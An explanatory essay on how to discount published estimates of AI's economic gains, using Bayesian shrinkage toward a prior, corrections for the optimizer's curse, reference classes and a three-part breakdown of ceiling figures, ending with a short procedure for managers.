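Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for discounting estimates according to how rough they are in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Charity supporters were ranking donations by estimates of the good they would do, without allowing for how rough those estimates were. He compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoided the problem by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the average score of 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three 5-star reviews scores about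 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Karnofsky also objects to arbitrary discounts, such as multiplying every optimistic estimate by 10 or 20 percent. These discounts don't depend on how weak the evidence is or how far the claim is from the prior. For example, halving estimates of 7 and 70 percent gives 3.5 and 35 percent, while the formula gives 1.5 and 2.3 percent if both estimates have the same error.

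### Where the inputs come from

The 1 percent prior is close to Acemoglu's view. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he expects AI to raise US GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or by 1.40 to 1.56 percent with an investment boom. But one well-known sceptic is a narrow basis for a prior. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts of extra growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The two largest come from models in which AI automates nearly all work. The other twelve have a median of about 0.5 points a year, or roughly 5 percent over a decade, and a spread of about 1.1 on the log scale. The last row of the table uses this median and spread.

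That list needs adjusting before anyone uses it. Some of the forecasts measure total factor productivity, and others measure output per worker or GDP. Several also share inputs. An International Monetary Fund forecast uses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings, and the Bank for International Settlements based its assumption partly on Goldman Sachs's estimate. Anyone using the list to judge Goldman Sachs's figure should remove both that figure and the Bank for International Settlements forecast, which lowers the median to about 0.4 points a year.

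The report's error can be estimated by combining the errors in its parts. When an estimate multiplies several inputs whose errors are independent, the squares of their log errors add up. If the log error is 0.6 for the exposed share, 0.8 for the share worth automating, 0.6 for the cost saving and 0.8 for everything the formula leaves out, the total is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.64, or about 1.4. Log errors of 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to factors of 1.8 and 2.2, which are fairly modest given that the choice of AI rater alone can change average exposure 3.6-fold.

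This error covers both overestimates and underestimates. If a publisher's estimates are usually too high, the manager should correct for that before using the formula. Halving the 7 percent first lowers the final forecast only from 1.5 percent to 1.3 percent, because the report already had little weight.

Several reports should count for more than one if their errors are unrelated. Four independent estimates of 7 percent, each with an error of 1.4, would raise the forecast to 2.6 percent. If all four relied on the same exposure ratings and the same few trials, the forecast would be only slightly above 1.5 percent.

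Readers do best to write down their prior before reading the report, and to ask several other people for theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On the questions that have since been settled, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of "no change". The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

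### The optimizer's curse

A figure may also be too high because of how it was selected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is more likely than the others to be a large overestimate. Similarly, when the lowest bid wins a building contract, the winner has probably underestimated the cost.

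If three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks when one option really is better, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006. Their 2007 correction puts it at 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard error apart.

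With an error of 1.4 on the log scale, someone who quotes the largest of three equally good estimates of AI's potential will typically be more than three times too high. With 30 to choose from, the largest is typically about 16 times too high. Journalists and salespeople often select figures this way, and a reader who sees only the chosen figure can't tell how many others there were.

The same thing happens inside a firm that ranks AI projects by expected savings. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice may be good and only the forecast of its payoff too optimistic. That holds if the estimates are about equally reliable, but if some projects have much less reliable estimates, the firm will tend to pick those projects. The blogger titotal simulated this in *The best cause will disappoint you*, with speculative and well-grounded options that were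 equally good on average. Estimates for the speculative options had errors four times as large, and a speculative option ranked first 93 percent of the time. Ignoring the speculative options nearly doubled the average result.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate before ranking, using a weight specific to that estimate, which they call "disciplined skepticism". With a prior of 1 percent and a spread of 0.7, a claim of 40 percent with an error of 2.8 shrinks to 1.2 percent. It then ranks below the 7 percent claim, which shrinks to 1.5 percent. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which similarly found that the most extreme performers are not the most impressive when extreme results are a sign of unreliability.

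### Breaking a ceiling into parts

The shrinkage formula needs a prior and a report about the same quantity. Many published figures are ceilings, so the reader has to convert them into something that could happen by a date:

value by a date = ceiling × capture rate by then × share caused by AI

Each part should have a range and a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Planners already use reference classes for building projects, and Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Planners usually estimate a project's cost from its own details, the "inside view", and then add something for surprises. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reports that this addition is often 10 percent and describes the method as arbitrary. With a reference class,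 planners look up how far similar projects went over budget and add enough to keep the risk of an overrun at a level they accept.

A company could use the results of its past projects to discount promised savings. Suppose ten earlier software projects delivered 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 percent of the savings their sponsors had promised. Eight of the ten delivered at least 30 percent. A manager who wants to be 80 percent sure of meeting her budget would therefore count on $300,000 from a new project that promises $1 million.

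Cognizant's $4.5 trillion is a suitable example for a whole economy because it is a ceiling that doesn't account for adoption. At an average exposure of 39 percent, it implies total wages of about $11.5 trillion. The low and high values below are meant to leave a one-in-ten chance that the true value is lower than the range and a one-in-ten chance that it is higher.

| Part | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
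|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $1.6tn | $3.1tn | $5.9tn | The same wages at average exposures of 14% and 51%, the range across AI raters |
| Capture rate by 2031 | 10% | 20% | 40% | Big data, which captured under 30% in several sectors after five years |
| Share caused by AI | 50% | 67% | 90% | Mostly judgement |

The middle values give about $410 billion a year, about a tenth of the headline figure. If the three errors are independent, the 80 percent range is $150 billion to $1.1 trillion. Multiplying the three low ends gives $80 billion and multiplying the three high ends gives $2.1 trillion, but the three parts are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The result still includes software and checking costs.

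The share of the gains caused by AI has the weakest support. Firms that buy AI often redesign their work and retrain staff at the same time, and they might have done some of that anyway. To estimate the share, researchers would need to compare the gains firms report with the gains in randomised trials at similar firms, but they rarely have both.

The one check on the total is the 2.1 percent of hours that US workers report saving with generative AI, which is worth about $240 billion at the same wages. Either the low end of $150 billion should be higher, or workers overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's study did.

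$410 billion is about 1.4 percent of a $30 trillion economy, close to the shrinkage result of 1.5 percent. This agreement is weak confirmation because both numbers depend on exposure ratings. Combining the two discounts by applying a 20 percent capture rate to the 1.5 percent would count slow adoption twice, since Acemoglu's 1 percent already assumes that firms will find only 23 percent of exposed work worth automating.

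### If AI has no fair reference class

Karnofsky points out that reference classes are debatable. A charity that treats intestinal worms could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and each group would give a different prior. AI is even harder to place, since it looks like a slow, modest gain when compared with office software and a slow but enormous one when compared with electricity. If AI systems end up doing most research, there may be no earlier case to compare them with.

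In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning besides counting similar cases, and suggests dropping the term. He recalls someone arguing that forecasters must rely on outside views because nobody has seen human-level AI take off. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

A partial answer is to choose a reference class for each part of the estimate instead of one for AI as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, highly accurate generalist forecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 percent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology.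 The generalists expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general rule that new technology disappoints would have improved the carbon forecasts and made the AI ones worse. Past rollouts are a reasonable reference class for the share of AI's potential that will be realized, but they provide little evidence about how large that potential will become.

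### When the prior is the untestable part

A sceptic can choose a prior so low and so narrow that no report will change it. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the Bayesian correction works for organisations with plenty of data on past estimates and outcomes, but that most people who recommend it have no such data. They make up a prior even though, as the essay puts it, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution," and the mathematics then makes their guess look more authoritative than it is.

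*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies an optimizer's-curse model to estimates of threats to humanity's survival and shows how large the effect can be. A reply, *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?*, objects that the model practically excludes high-probability threats by assumption and never updates on evidence. If so, much of the discount comes from the prior.

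The discount also depends on the shape of the prior. Karnofsky's main example uses ordinary numbers instead of logarithms and assumes that the error grows with the claim, so above a certain point a bigger claim moves the forecast less. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting for priors but said that some of the cases fit neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution. Karnofsky doubts that people can usually do the calculation formally, and would rather state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

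Coverage Critic suggests using several different models and testing them where possible. That is sound advice, but the manager still needs a number for her budget. She can at least show her prior, show the result under someone else's, and say what would change it. A prior based on Acemoglu's estimate can be checked against actual use. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of work by 2034, and by August 2026 American workers were already using generative AI for 5.3 percent of their hours. Some of that use may not be worth its cost, so this doesn't refute his estimate, but anyone still using 1 percent as a prior should explain why.

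### Widening as well as lowering

A single discounted figure of 1.5 percent can be as misleading as the original 7 percent. With the manager's inputs, the formula gives an 80 percent chance that the gain is between 0.7 and 3.3 percent. The average outcome is 1.8 percent, above the median of 1.5 percent, because in this model the gain could be several points above the median but can't be far below it.

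That range is probably too narrow. The formula assumes both spreads are correct, so its range is always narrower than the prior's, even when the report contradicts the prior. A simple way to allow for doubt about the prior is to run the calculation with two different priors. The sceptical prior gave 1.5 percent, and the one from the twelve published forecasts gave 5.7 percent. Giving both answers equal weight produces a middle forecast of 2.6 percent and an 80 percent range of roughly 0.8 to 12 percent, which includes the report's 7 percent.

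Economists' forecasts also span a wider range if AI improves fast. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave very rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. In that case, their median forecast was 3.5 percent annual GDP growth by 2050, a point above their overall forecast, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. An extra point of growth a year raises GDP by about 10 percent over a decade. If the average gain in the other cases is 1.8 percent, the rapid case contributes 1.4 points of an expected gain of 2.9 percent, so a plan that ignores it as unlikely leaves out nearly half of the expected gain.

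Low estimates need to be checked as carefully as high ones. Under the prior of 5 percent with a spread of 1.1, a reported 1 percent with an error of 1.4 is revised up to 2.7 percent. A low figure can also be out of date, because most ceilings describe the AI systems that existed when someone rated the tasks, while the capture rate applies to a later year. If a ceiling rose at the pace at which McKinsey has raised its estimate of automatable work, it would grow by 10 to 15 percent in five years, and Merali's projection of better models implies a much larger rise. An estimator should therefore rate a ceiling for the year she is forecasting and extend the high end of its range further than the low end.

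### A short procedure

1. Use a figure if it has a unit and a date, and its method is public enough to judge the error. Turn a ceiling into a dated value with the three-part formula. Shrink any other estimate toward a prior, and publish the range and the result under a second prior.
2. Use a figure only for ranking if its level depends on the rater or on shared assumptions, as with exposure scores. The same goes for a list of projects that one team estimated in one way. If some of the estimates are much shakier than others, shrink them before ranking.
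3. Set a figure aside if its error is at least three times the prior's spread, because its weight is then 0.1 or less. Do the same if nobody can say how the publisher produced it. Keep any inputs that someone measured.
4. Revisit the forecast on a fixed date each year, and sooner if AI passes a test it had failed when the ceiling was set, if adoption leaves the forecast range, or if a trial measures one of the inputs. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces the gap between the lowest and highest growth forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. Change only the input that the new evidence bears on, and keep the old version with its date so that others can see what moved.
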